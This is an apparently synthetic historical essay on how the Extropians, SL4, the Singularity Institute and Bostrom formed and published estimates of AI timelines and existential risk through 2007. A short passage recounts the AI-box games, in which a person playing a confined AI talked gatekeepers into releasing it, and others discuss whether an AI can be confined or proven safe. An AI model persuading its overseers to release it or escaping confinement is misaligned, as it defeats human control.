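# Publishing estimates of AI risk: the Singularity Institute, the transhumanist mailing lists and what followed

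## The people, the mailing lists and the kinds of estimate in dispute

From the late 1990s a small circle of transhumanists argued online about when machines would become more intelligent than people, and whether humanity would survive their arrival. This slowly led to a second argument, about whether anyone should put a probability on the danger and whether anyone who had done so should publish it. Nobody organized a debate on that question, and the early quarrels were mostly about dates and mechanisms. The clearest arguments found so far about publishing numerical risk estimates come from 2008 to 2012, when several of the people involved had already disagreed with one another for a decade.

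### The groups and how they overlapped

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits. In the 1990s many transhumanists met on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a nonprofit that two graduate students had started. *A double feature on the extropians* describes the subscribers as techno-optimist libertarians. The prominent subscribers it names include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager writing about AI.

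A September 1998 thread about Vernor Vinge shows the kind of people who took part. Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had popularised the word "Singularity", which in these debates means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that participants expected to follow. Fifteen posts survive in a selection (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), including four by Hanson, two by Yudkowsky and two by Vinge himself.

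Yudkowsky wanted a narrower conversation and opened lists of his own. The one that lasted was SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale ranking beliefs about the future by how startling they were. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one. Advanced topics took priority over going through the basics again. SL4's members were hardly a separate group, though. Its chat room ran on the Extropy Institute's server, and according to SL4's chat page there was "considerable overlap" between the people in the two organisations' rooms.

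In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. For some years it did little beyond supporting Yudkowsky's research. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

Bostrom took a more academic approach. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, hoping to make transhumanism more respectable in universities than it looked on the Extropians list. The association published *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom 2003), a long introduction to the subject that Bostrom compiled with help from more than fifty others. He also became an adviser to the Singularity Institute.

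In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. One of his first hires was Anders Sandberg, another Swede, and both men had been Extropians (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). The institute began with work on human enhancement and turned towards AI around 2010. It closed on 16 April 2024 after a long quarrel with the university's philosophy faculty.

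Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future, began at the Oxford institute in November 2006. Hanson, a research associate there, wrote for it, as did Yudkowsky, who posted almost daily for long stretches. It later became Hanson's personal blog, and Yudkowsky's posts became the first material on LessWrong, a community site that opened in 2009, sponsored by the Oxford institute. Many Singularity Institute people had also followed a mailing list about possible universes for years, according to *Everything-list and the Singularity*, a message inviting that list's readers to LessWrong.

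This affects how much weight to give agreement among them. When a Singularity Institute paper, an Oxford paper and a LessWrong thread present the same view of AI risk, they are not three independent pieces of evidence, because all three may have come out of the same discussions. The disagreements were not independent either. Hanson, for example, was one of the sharpest critics of Yudkowsky's picture of AI, and he had been on the same mailing lists for years.

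### Existential risk, Friendly AI and hard takeoff

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as under a worldwide tyranny that could never end. Bostrom gave the idea its academic form in a 2002 paper. Because the term covers more than extinction, a person's estimate of existential risk should be at least as high as their estimate of extinction risk, and readers need to know which of the two a percentage describes.

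Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed so that its goals are good for humans. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need and examined how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a human's. He and his colleagues wanted goals that would stay good while the system rewrote itself. Risk estimates depend on whether an AI's builders have solved this problem, since disaster is presumably much less likely if they have than if they never looked at it.

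Hard takeoff means a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. In *Re: making microsingularities*, a 2001 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky described a "fast path" on which AI passes a threshold and then "flashes off to superintelligence in relatively short order". He gave as the alternative an AI that reaches human level and stays there for the next fifty years, which he called "silly". His correspondent had complained that the fast path assumed an AI with wisdom and Friendliness already in it. Yudkowsky replied that he saw no connection between how fast an AI improves and whether it is Friendly.

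Some people on the lists took the slow alternative seriously. Hibbard (2003), in *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the main division in the whole discussion was between those who expected true AI to come gradually and those who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely, given a radical insight in AI design and a favourable course of self-improvement. By late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the point at length, a hard takeoff had the nickname "foom".

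How fast AI improves affects the risk, because slow improvement gives people time to notice a mistake and correct it. So two people can agree on the year human-level AI will arrive and still disagree widely about the risk.

### Dates, conditional risks and unconditional risks

Participants often conflated three different kinds of estimate. A timeline estimate gives a date, or a probability distribution over dates, for the arrival of advanced AI. A conditional risk estimate gives the probability of an existential catastrophe if somebody builds advanced AI. An unconditional risk estimate gives the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe by a certain date, such as 2100, allowing for the possibility that nobody has built advanced AI by then.

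An invented example shows the relation. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2100, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is built. Ignoring any delay between the building and the catastrophe, the unconditional risk by 2100 is

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%.

The forecaster can honestly give one audience the conditional figure, 20%, and another the unconditional figure, 10%, but a listener who hears both will suspect a change of mind. It is worse when two forecasters with different views give the same figure. A second forecaster might think advanced AI has only a 10% chance of arriving this century but is certain to be fatal if it does. This person's unconditional figure is also 10%, but the first forecaster will want to know how to make AI safer, while the second will see no point in anything except preventing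 it.

The multiplication also hides some choices. The conditional figure must average over all the ways AI might arrive by 2100, and AI that came in 2030 might well be more dangerous than AI that came in 2090 after decades of safety research. An AI built in 2099 might cause its catastrophe in 2105, outside the period. And if the forecaster removes the date and believes somebody will eventually build advanced AI, the 10% rises towards 20% without any change in how dangerous the forecaster thinks AI is.

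Much of what people wrote on the lists fits none of these categories. An early SL4 message by Greg A quotes a *Washington Post* report of March 2000 on the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy gave an outcome and a rough deadline but no probability, and "could" is compatible with one chance in two or one in a million. *Shock levels are point estimates* criticizes Yudkowsky's shock levels for a related fault, which is that placing oneself at a level means picking one future when one should spread belief over several. A commenter answered with percentages for how many of four developments would come about, starting with 41% for none, 41% for one and 15% for two. These figures result from giving each development a 20% chance and treating the four as independent, which is a strong assumption because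 progress in one technology may well bring on another.

By 2012 these kinds of estimate were easier to tell apart in print. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the Singularity Institute, open by saying that humans may create human-level AI this century and that a rapid rise to far greater intelligence may follow. They then ask how likely this is and what the consequences will be. The first claim is about timelines, the second is about takeoff, and the question about consequences is about outcomes. A person can be confident about any one of these while having no idea about the others.

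### Forming a number, acting on it and publishing it

Forming an estimate, acting on it and publishing it are also separate choices. A researcher might work out a figure privately to check whether her beliefs are consistent, but distrust it too much to act on it. A donor might give money to AI safety because the danger seems real and few people are working on it, without ever naming a percentage. Someone else might form a number, change careers because of it, and still keep it private.

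Some people oppose publishing estimates because readers may mistake a rough guess for a measurement, or remember the figure and forget the argument. Another concern is information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. For example, an honest short timeline might encourage a race to build advanced AI. But publishing a number also helps critics find the step they reject, lets donors compare one cause with another, and makes it harder for the forecaster to claim later to have meant something else. An argument against publishing an estimate isn't necessarily an argument against making one, but people in these disputes have often confused the two.

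### Subjective probability, and why extinction is hard to score

No one can get a probability of AI catastrophe by counting past cases, because there are none. Any figure is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. A bet is the usual way to explain what the number means. Someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 20% should regard 20 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Subjective probabilities are not arbitrary, because a person's probabilities have to fit together under the rules of probability. Someone who accepts the 50% and the 20% in the example above cannot consistently put the unconditional risk at 3%.

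A forecaster can obey the rules and still forecast badly. Calibration measures how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she gives a 20% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 20 of them, she is well calibrated at that level. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A single dry day shows very little, because dry weather is the more likely outcome under a forecast of either 20% or 40%.

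Human extinction fails this test in nearly every respect. It can happen at most once, the wait may last decades, and if it happens nobody will be left to collect on a bet or enter the result. This also distorts scoring rules. The common Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who said 10% gets 0.01 if humanity survives and would get 0.81 if it did not, but no one could record the 0.81. A forecaster who said 0% gets a perfect score if anyone is left to calculate it. So although the Brier score normally rewards people for stating what they believe, in this case it rewards them for saying that extinction is impossible.

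If somebody builds advanced AI and humanity survives, that outcome will still favour a conditional risk estimate of 20% over one of 80% by a factor of four, because the first gave survival an 80% chance and the second gave it 20%. Some philosophers dispute this inference because no one could have observed extinction. If nobody builds advanced AI, the conditional estimates can't be tested. After an existential catastrophe short of extinction, survivors could score the estimates, though they might not be free to publish the results.

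Timeline estimates, such as Yudkowsky's early dates for the Singularity, are much easier to check than estimates of extinction risk, because once the date has passed, anyone can see whether the event happened. No estimate of extinction risk can be tested this way. A person's record on dates, or on smaller questions about technology, is some evidence of their judgement, but how far that record applies to a question with no precedent is also a matter of judgement.

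### What survives of the record

The history depends on list archives, old web pages, and memoirs and chronologies by people close to the groups. The largest gap is at the beginning. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996), the president of the Extropy Institute, told a subscriber that no archive existed for the first five years of the Extropians list and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. Three years later, Yudkowsky learned from another subscriber that the early list had been open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy its posts to anyone else. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria.

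The record is abundant from 1996 onward. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* contains about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. A successor list begins after a gap that one reader of the tool estimates at a year and a half, bringing the total to 256,000 messages. A mirror preserves the SL4 archive. Some older opinions also survive elsewhere, including predictions that Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians made in 1995.

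Memoirs only partly fill the early gap. In a recollection on Roots of Progress, a co-founder of the Extropy Institute says that the list was discussing many ideas now considered prophetic "from the early 1990s". He may be right, but there is no archive for those years. Sandberg (2024) calls his own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, neither unbiased nor complete.

A different problem with old web pages is that their writers revised them. A surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) includes a later note that much of the document became obsolete once the Singularity Institute existed, so readers have to work out which sentences date from which year. Chronologies pass on errors, so messages from the time are better guides where they exist. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the change of name to 2012, a year too early. It dates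 the launch of Yudkowsky's Singularitarian mailing list to 11 March 1999, but *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced on 5 April that the list would open on 11 April. The *Timeline* also credits Yudkowsky with founding Overcoming Bias, which Sandberg describes as a project of the Oxford institute.

The first risk percentage in the mailing list archives may not be the first that anyone gave. It is also hard to tell why someone gave no estimate. A subscriber who argued about AI for years without stating a probability may not have had one, or may have had one and thought it better not to post it.

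## 1996 to 2001: published dates for the Singularity

The first numerical estimates in this debate were dates for the Singularity, which people readily published in conference papers, on web pages and, in one case, on T-shirts. Occasionally someone also posted an estimate of the odds of disaster.

### Vinge's thirty years

At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

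His evidence was mostly about hardware. Computers had become faster at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and he expected that to continue. To get a date from that trend, he also needed to know how fast a computer must be to match a brain, and experts disagreed widely about this. At a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people generally believed. If so, computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

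Counted from 1992, Moravec's ten to forty years runs from 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's range. But matching the brain's hardware was only a precondition. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He also took the ten-billion case seriously, and thought that if it was right, there might never be a Singularity, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines and hardware progress would level off.

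Vinge didn't say how surprised he would be by a date outside this range, so his sentence is consistent with giving the years 2005 to 2030 a 70% chance or a 95% chance. He quoted a more definite forecast from the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge put no number on the danger, but he called the physical extinction of humanity "one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to his dates and called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic outcome" for the fairly near future, which leaves open how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

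### The objections that Hanson collected

Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to write comments for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and the discussion moved to the Extropians list for two weeks that September. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments by eight of the participants.

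Few of them offered a rival date, though the novelist Damien Broderick mentioned 2050, or perhaps 2020. The better objections were to inferring a date from a trend. Alexander Chislenko, another Extropian, recalled that people had once extrapolated population and then energy use, and that both curves had slowed down. People then extrapolated expansion into space, but turned to computer memory and speed before that curve had time to slow. He thought forecasters tend to pick whatever is just about to peak. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he went on doubling his height every five years. He also argued that a computer a million times faster would give people only very fast insects if an insect's intelligence was all they could model.

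Max More of the Extropy Institute accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not yet raised it. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

Yudkowsky had an argument for the opposite view, and Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth. Under human designers, computer performance doubles every couple of years, and at that rate computers reach human equivalence around 2035. After that the computers can do the designing. Suppose that a doubling takes two years of a designer's thinking time, and that the designer now runs on the machines it is improving. The first doubling takes two years by the calendar, the next takes one because the designer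 thinks twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years, if physics allowed it.

Hanson replied, in his own comment on Vinge, that people make the easiest improvements first. Engineers had been getting better computer tools for decades without any acceleration in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, because their design problems had also become harder. In the example above, if each doubling needs twice as much thinking as the last, the faster designer only keeps pace and every doubling still takes two years. So the explosion depends on how quickly the problems get harder, which nobody had measured. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson concluded from historical trends that the world economy might enter a much faster mode of growth in "roughly another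 century and a half", unless some technology greatly raised the return on investment before then.

Vinge did little to defend his dates. In *Singularity*, a reply that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress and that progress after it would be harder to understand. In his answer, also under *Singularity*, Hanson complained that Vinge had "dramatic opinions about how soon this will happen" but was unwilling to "elaborate on or defend them". He made a similar complaint about Drexler, who he said had expressed dramatic opinions about nanotechnology in private but had not, so far as Hanson knew, defended them in public. Hanson wanted forecasters to publish their reasons, but he wasn't asking anyone for a probability of doom.

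### Bostrom's calculation

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) set out "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. Most of the case is arithmetic that a reader can check.

He first estimated the brain's computing power. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, which carry signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits each. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as close to an upper limit, because the brain seems to duplicate much of its work. He took a lower figure of 10¹⁴ from Moravec, who had compared the human retina with robot vision programs doing a similar job and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

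The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching the lower figure would take about six doublings, and reaching the upper one about sixteen. Bostrom assumed that a doubling took between 12 and 18 months, and gave dates of 2004 to 2008 for the lower figure and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. Both ranges are slightly later than these doublings imply. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines.

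For the software, he proposed copying the brain's learning methods, and estimated how long neuroscientists would take to understand them well enough: "A wild guess: something like fifteen years." That gave 2012. He had reasons for optimism, such as evidence that one region of the cortex can take over another's work, which suggested there might be only a few basic principles to discover. But the final date is no more reliable than the guess about software, however careful the hardware calculation is.

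In a postscript added in October 2005, he reported that, within the years he had predicted, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's figure for the brain. Yet there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that by "the case for" he had not meant to deny that there was a case against. All things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. He gave this number ten years after the original paper, whose readers could easily have supposed that he thought superintelligence by that date was more likely than not.

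Vinge's and Bostrom's dates agree fairly well, but this is weak support for either because both men relied on Moravec and on the same hardware trend. Bostrom also thanked Hanson and Sandberg, among others, for comments on his draft.

### Yudkowsky's target dates

Yudkowsky's dates are harder to interpret because he often meant them as goals. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he explained that the "Singularity 2005" on his T-shirts was a target date, not a prediction. His guess was the same as Vinge's, 2005 to 2030, though he wouldn't be surprised if the Singularity happened the next day. He also said he would have given a 5% chance of a Singularity when the researcher Douglas Lenat ran Eurisko, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb.

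Yudkowsky made the same distinction in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he called "an interventionist timeline". He was not projecting the future but "describing how to change it". He planned to do this with a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005. He did not think these were the most likely dates, but he thought 2010 was probably the deadline for building it before more destructive technologies arrived.

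Missing a target is not the same as getting a forecast wrong, but setting a target implies some belief about what is possible. Yudkowsky stated his belief in a 2001 version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, where he wrote that he would have a "reasonable chance" of reaching the Singularity in 2005 if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. Nobody gave him that funding, so his estimate can't be scored.

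The most precise date of the period was also the least serious as a forecast. On 18 October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) posted his "hoped-for timeline" to the Extropians list in *The next 100 months*. Nothing much happens until 2007. Then the Singularity Institute, which did not exist yet, obtains the world's spare computing power for one day and announces the test of an AI in a press release full of technobabble. The AI starts running on 8 January 2008. By 9 a.m. Eastern time it is rewriting itself, an hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity occurs across the planet with "No fuss. No mess. No time to panic." The January date falls just inside the hundred months of the title, which may be the main reason Yudkowsky chose it. The post is serious about how events ought to go, with a small group acting in near secrecy and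 a takeoff lasting five hours.

The Institute's introductory web page of October 2000 gave a more straightforward forecast in the Institute's own name. Its "best guess" was that the Institute's AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though the page warned that this depended heavily on funding.

Yudkowsky also explained how he had once arrived at the range of 2005 to 2020. His "real guess" had been around 2008 to 2015, and he widened it from seven years to fifteen by "moving the dates outward until it didn't seem very likely" that the Singularity would fall outside them. Widening the range is a good habit, because people's first ranges are usually too narrow, but "very likely" has the same problem as Vinge's "surprised". 2005 was the date before which he thought the Singularity unlikely, so it is a mistake to quote it as his forecast.

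### Nanotechnology as the deadline

The urgency came from a different technology, molecular nanotechnology, which Drexler had described as tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. One fear was "grey goo", self-copying machines that escape control and consume everything. Yudkowsky thought war was much more likely. *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, a message from August 1999, gives the reason as "Yudkowsky's Fourth Threat", the rule that people always use technologies with military potential.

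Yudkowsky expected such weapons soon. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes at length a passage on the timing from *Staring into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996 and revised until 2001. One graph, as he remembered it, showed the smallest objects people could manipulate shrinking to the scale of atoms around 2035. He believed Drexler's rough estimate was 2013. His own guess was "no later than 2010", because laboratories could already position single atoms and make any protein they liked. He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain.

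In March 1999 he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", in a passage preserved in a reply by den Otter, another subscriber. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI was 2020, but expected nanotechnological war before 2015. At the extremes, he thought his own AI project might succeed by 2006 and the war might begin as early as 2003.

He gave disaster a chance of at least 70% and put nanotechnological war between 2003 and 2015, but he didn't attach the percentage to the dates, so the two can't be combined into a 70% forecast of extinction by 2015. The quoted passages also don't settle whether "making it" meant only reaching superintelligence or also a good outcome afterwards. A day later, Billy Brown quoted him as saying that humanity's treatment by superintelligences was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". If the 30% was only the chance of reaching superintelligence,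 the chance of a good outcome was half that, about 15%. If the 30% already included the coinflip, he must have thought humanity had about a 60% chance of reaching superintelligence, ignoring other routes to safety.

Neither den Otter nor Brown objected to Yudkowsky posting such figures. Brown disagreed with the odds, and thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving the new technologies even without an early AI. Den Otter proposed leaving the planet, perhaps for Mars. Yudkowsky told him that the chance of some people surviving a Singularity while others died in it was "effectively zero".

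### Why AI had to come first

Yudkowsky concluded that someone should build a seed AI as fast as possible. If nanotechnology kills everyone when it comes first, the chance of a good outcome is

P(good outcome) = P(AI comes first) × P(good outcome, given that AI comes first).

Hurrying is meant to raise the first factor. The argument for it works only if the expected dates for AI and nanotechnology are close enough for a determined group to reverse their order. On Yudkowsky's realistic dates, AI arrives at least five years after nanotechnology, so an ordinary pace of research means extinction. On his optimistic date for AI, 2006, it has a chance of arriving first. If nanotechnology were not due until 2060, AI would arrive first without any hurry, and its builders would have decades to be careful. If nanotechnology were due in 2003 and no effort could produce an AI before 2020, hurrying would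 be useless, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

It also depends on haste not changing the second factor, the chance of a good outcome if the project beats nanotechnology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful project has a 20% chance of beating nanotechnology and a 50% chance of a good outcome if it does, which makes 10% overall. A hurried project has a 60% chance of beating nanotechnology. If the second factor is still 50%, hurrying triples the overall chance of a good outcome to 30%. But if haste reduces the second factor to 10%, the overall chance is only 6%, which is worse than the careful project's 10%.

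Coinflip odds were not safe, but speed seemed to add no danger because Yudkowsky believed that the builders could do little to change the odds, except perhaps to make them worse by interfering. In his 1998 comment on Vinge he argued that superintelligent beings would be better than humans at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. He called programming an AI with arbitrary goals, such as serving humans, "a hideously bad idea". If the machines exterminated people, he thought, they would do so for reasons that the victims would accept if they were intelligent enough to follow them. He admitted that this assumed moral questions have true answers, and that otherwise he could be "suicidally wrong". His coinflip estimate seems to have been about questions of this kind, not about how often engineers make mistakes.

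Bostrom took the opposite view in the same collection, arguing that a superintelligence might never discover a worthier purpose than the one it started with, and might turn the matter of the universe into park benches. He expected it to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, but he said little about how likely that was. If the outcome depends on avoiding such a mistake, moving quickly is risky.

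Winning the race helps only if the first superintelligence can then stop everyone else's nanotechnology. In his comment, Sandberg doubted that any one technology would give its owner such dominance. The United States built nuclear weapons first but could not control their development worldwide.

Yudkowsky also had plans in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. People could try to keep some of humanity alive in space stations, but he thought it would be more effective to design a crude seed AI in advance and run it on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. This would shorten the dangerous interval between the two technologies, though they would still arrive in the wrong order.

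### The Institute and the disavowal

*The Plan to Singularity* called for a nonprofit to pay for this work, starting with one or two full-time developers. Yudkowsky doubted that such a small staff could meet a date of 2005 or 2010, and he hoped for rich supporters in Silicon Valley. He and his co-founders set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The dates were guesses, but they had a practical effect, because a group that expected nanotechnology in 2060 would have had no such reason to hurry.

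He also considered whether people who believed in the Singularity should tone it down to avoid causing panic. Perhaps they should in introductory material, he wrote, but there was no point in censoring the advanced web pages, since someone else would spread the idea if they didn't. He thought a short article could leave things out if readers who went on to the full account would not feel deceived. He was thinking about hostile publicity and regulation, and he didn't single out dates or probabilities as dangerous to publish. He claimed no authority for the *Plan* itself, only the belief that publishing it "will prove better than not publishing it".

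By October 2000 the Institute's grounds for confidence had shifted a little. On its introductory page, it answered "Yes" to the question of whether superhuman minds would be friendly to humanity, but only "with respect to our proposed AI design". By December 2004 Yudkowsky had given up the older belief altogether, and he wrote in an SL4 message that month that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

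Yudkowsky eventually said that readers should treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he did not share. That includes the T-shirts, the 30% and the Institute's window of 2005 to 2020. In this disavowal he did not explain what had been wrong with the dates, as distinct from the moral theory, and Garfinkel still counted them in 2022 when he assessed Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

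## 2001 to 2007: the turn from dates to arguments about danger

Yudkowsky had argued for hurrying on the assumption that an AI's builders could do little to change how it would treat people. When he gave up that assumption, he came to see haste as dangerous, because a hurried project was more likely to get the AI's goals wrong. The Singularity Institute still meant to build an AI, but it talked less about when the Singularity would come and more about how an AI could go wrong. By 2007 Yudkowsky had largely stopped giving dates or odds.

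The change took several years. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute did not change the original statement of purpose on its tax returns until 2007. In July 2001 it began developing Flare, a programming language for AI work, which it cancelled in 2003. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent.

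### Planning for the worst case

*Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, already made an argument that did not depend on dates. Yudkowsky pointed out that "conservative" means different things to a forecaster and an engineer. Someone estimating a toll bridge's revenue should assume half as many drivers as expected, while the engineer should assume ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster expects an AI to improve over months or years, with human help, and expects people to be able to shut it down if the first version goes wrong. A cautious designer prepares for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours and assumes the first version must contain no irrecoverable errors.

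One can plan for a hard takeoff while thinking it unlikely. Yudkowsky in fact thought it the most likely course, and said so, but the design argument didn't depend on that. He supported it with a comparison of stakes. An AI that runs a city's traffic has a few million lives in its hands, while a superhuman AI with nanotechnology has billions. On strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the second case should count for as much as the certainty of the first. With about six billion people alive in 2001, that is

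0.001 × 6 billion = 6 million people.

Yudkowsky wrote that he was not "a strictly arithmetical utilitarian" and wanted to draw only the general lesson that designers should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities.

This argument gets weaker as the precautions become more burdensome. Yudkowsky recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little", and admitted that sufficiently pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible. If preparing for a hard takeoff would delay a project by ten years, builders who also feared a nanotechnological war would want to know whether the chance of a hard takeoff was 0.1% or 50%. They couldn't learn this from the bridge comparison.

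The designer also assumed that people could not keep an AI confined by force. Yudkowsky tried out a related idea in a game in which he played a confined AI and a volunteer "gatekeeper" decided whether to release it. The gatekeepers in the first two games, in March and July 2002, both let him out. Two games are weak evidence of how often an AI would succeed, but they cast some doubt on the claim that no sensible person would ever release one.

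### Proof before building

By 2004 the Institute had made caution a formal policy. Emerson (2004) announced it in *The SIAI Voice*, a bulletin he sent to SL4 on 18 May as the Institute's new executive director. The Institute would not start any project with "a major potential for existential risk" until someone had proved that the net result would be good for all of humanity. It described its AI design as close to completion, and it had confirmed two members of a development team and was looking for more. But the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work, and Emerson asked donors to fund a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky to do it.

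The Institute still wanted to speed up the Singularity. The bulletin advised that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence", and in the same sentence that protecting the Singularity meant working on Friendly AI. It also forecast that AI would probably arrive before brain-computer interfaces good enough to raise human intelligence, and gave this as one reason for a small organisation to work on AI. It dated neither technology, though four years earlier the Institute had named 2008 or 2010 as the probable time for its own AI to pass human level.

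The Institute also began warning a wider public. It planned a website, *3 Laws Unsafe*, for the release of the film *I, Robot* in July 2004, to argue that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics did not solve the problem of building a moral AI.

The policy seemed to make risk estimates unnecessary, since a project backed by a proof would have no odds to publish. On 25 May 2004, a week after the bulletin, three people argued about whether such a proof was possible, apparently on SL4. Michael Wilson, then a frequent poster there, wanted to constrain an AI so that it was "theoretically impossible" for it to leave the set of states its designers wanted, which he thought would be "hideously difficult". Goertzel suspected that a highly intelligent, self-modifying system could not be constrained this way, because it would always have some nonzero chance of reaching any state its hardware allowed.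 He wrote, "So, I suspect, one is inevitably dealing with probabilities." Yudkowsky found this odd. He answered that intelligence is the power to choose between futures, so more of it should make the outcome more predictable. He joked that, on Goertzel's view, if he became smart enough he would have to fear deciding to turn himself into a pumpkin.

Both men had a point. Goertzel's "nonzero" could mean a chance too small to worry about, and he gave no reason why greater intelligence should make it larger. But hardware does fail at random, and in 2001 Yudkowsky himself had asked for designs that would survive radiation errors. A proof also covers only the system it describes, and that description may not match the real one. If some chance of failure always remains, somebody has to decide how much is acceptable, which is hard to do without an estimate.

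### Bostrom's 25%

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) published a numerical estimate and defined the probability of a risk as "the best current subjective estimate of the probability of the adverse outcome". His example was the first atomic bomb test, which had raised some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because people had to decide with the knowledge they had. On this definition, an estimate isn't mistaken just because the danger is later found not to have been real.

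Bostrom's figure covers existential risks of every kind. He thought that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure is easy to misquote because 25% is a lower limit, has no date attached, and covers more than extinction. Bostrom included futures in which people survive but never develop into "posthumans", beings with capacities far beyond those of present people. Someone content for humanity to stay roughly as it is might not call that a disaster.

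Bostrom ranked the ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, a nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A flawed superintelligence also appears in another of his categories, where it takes over and realises only a small part of what the future could have contained. He gave no separate probability for either case, and offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion.

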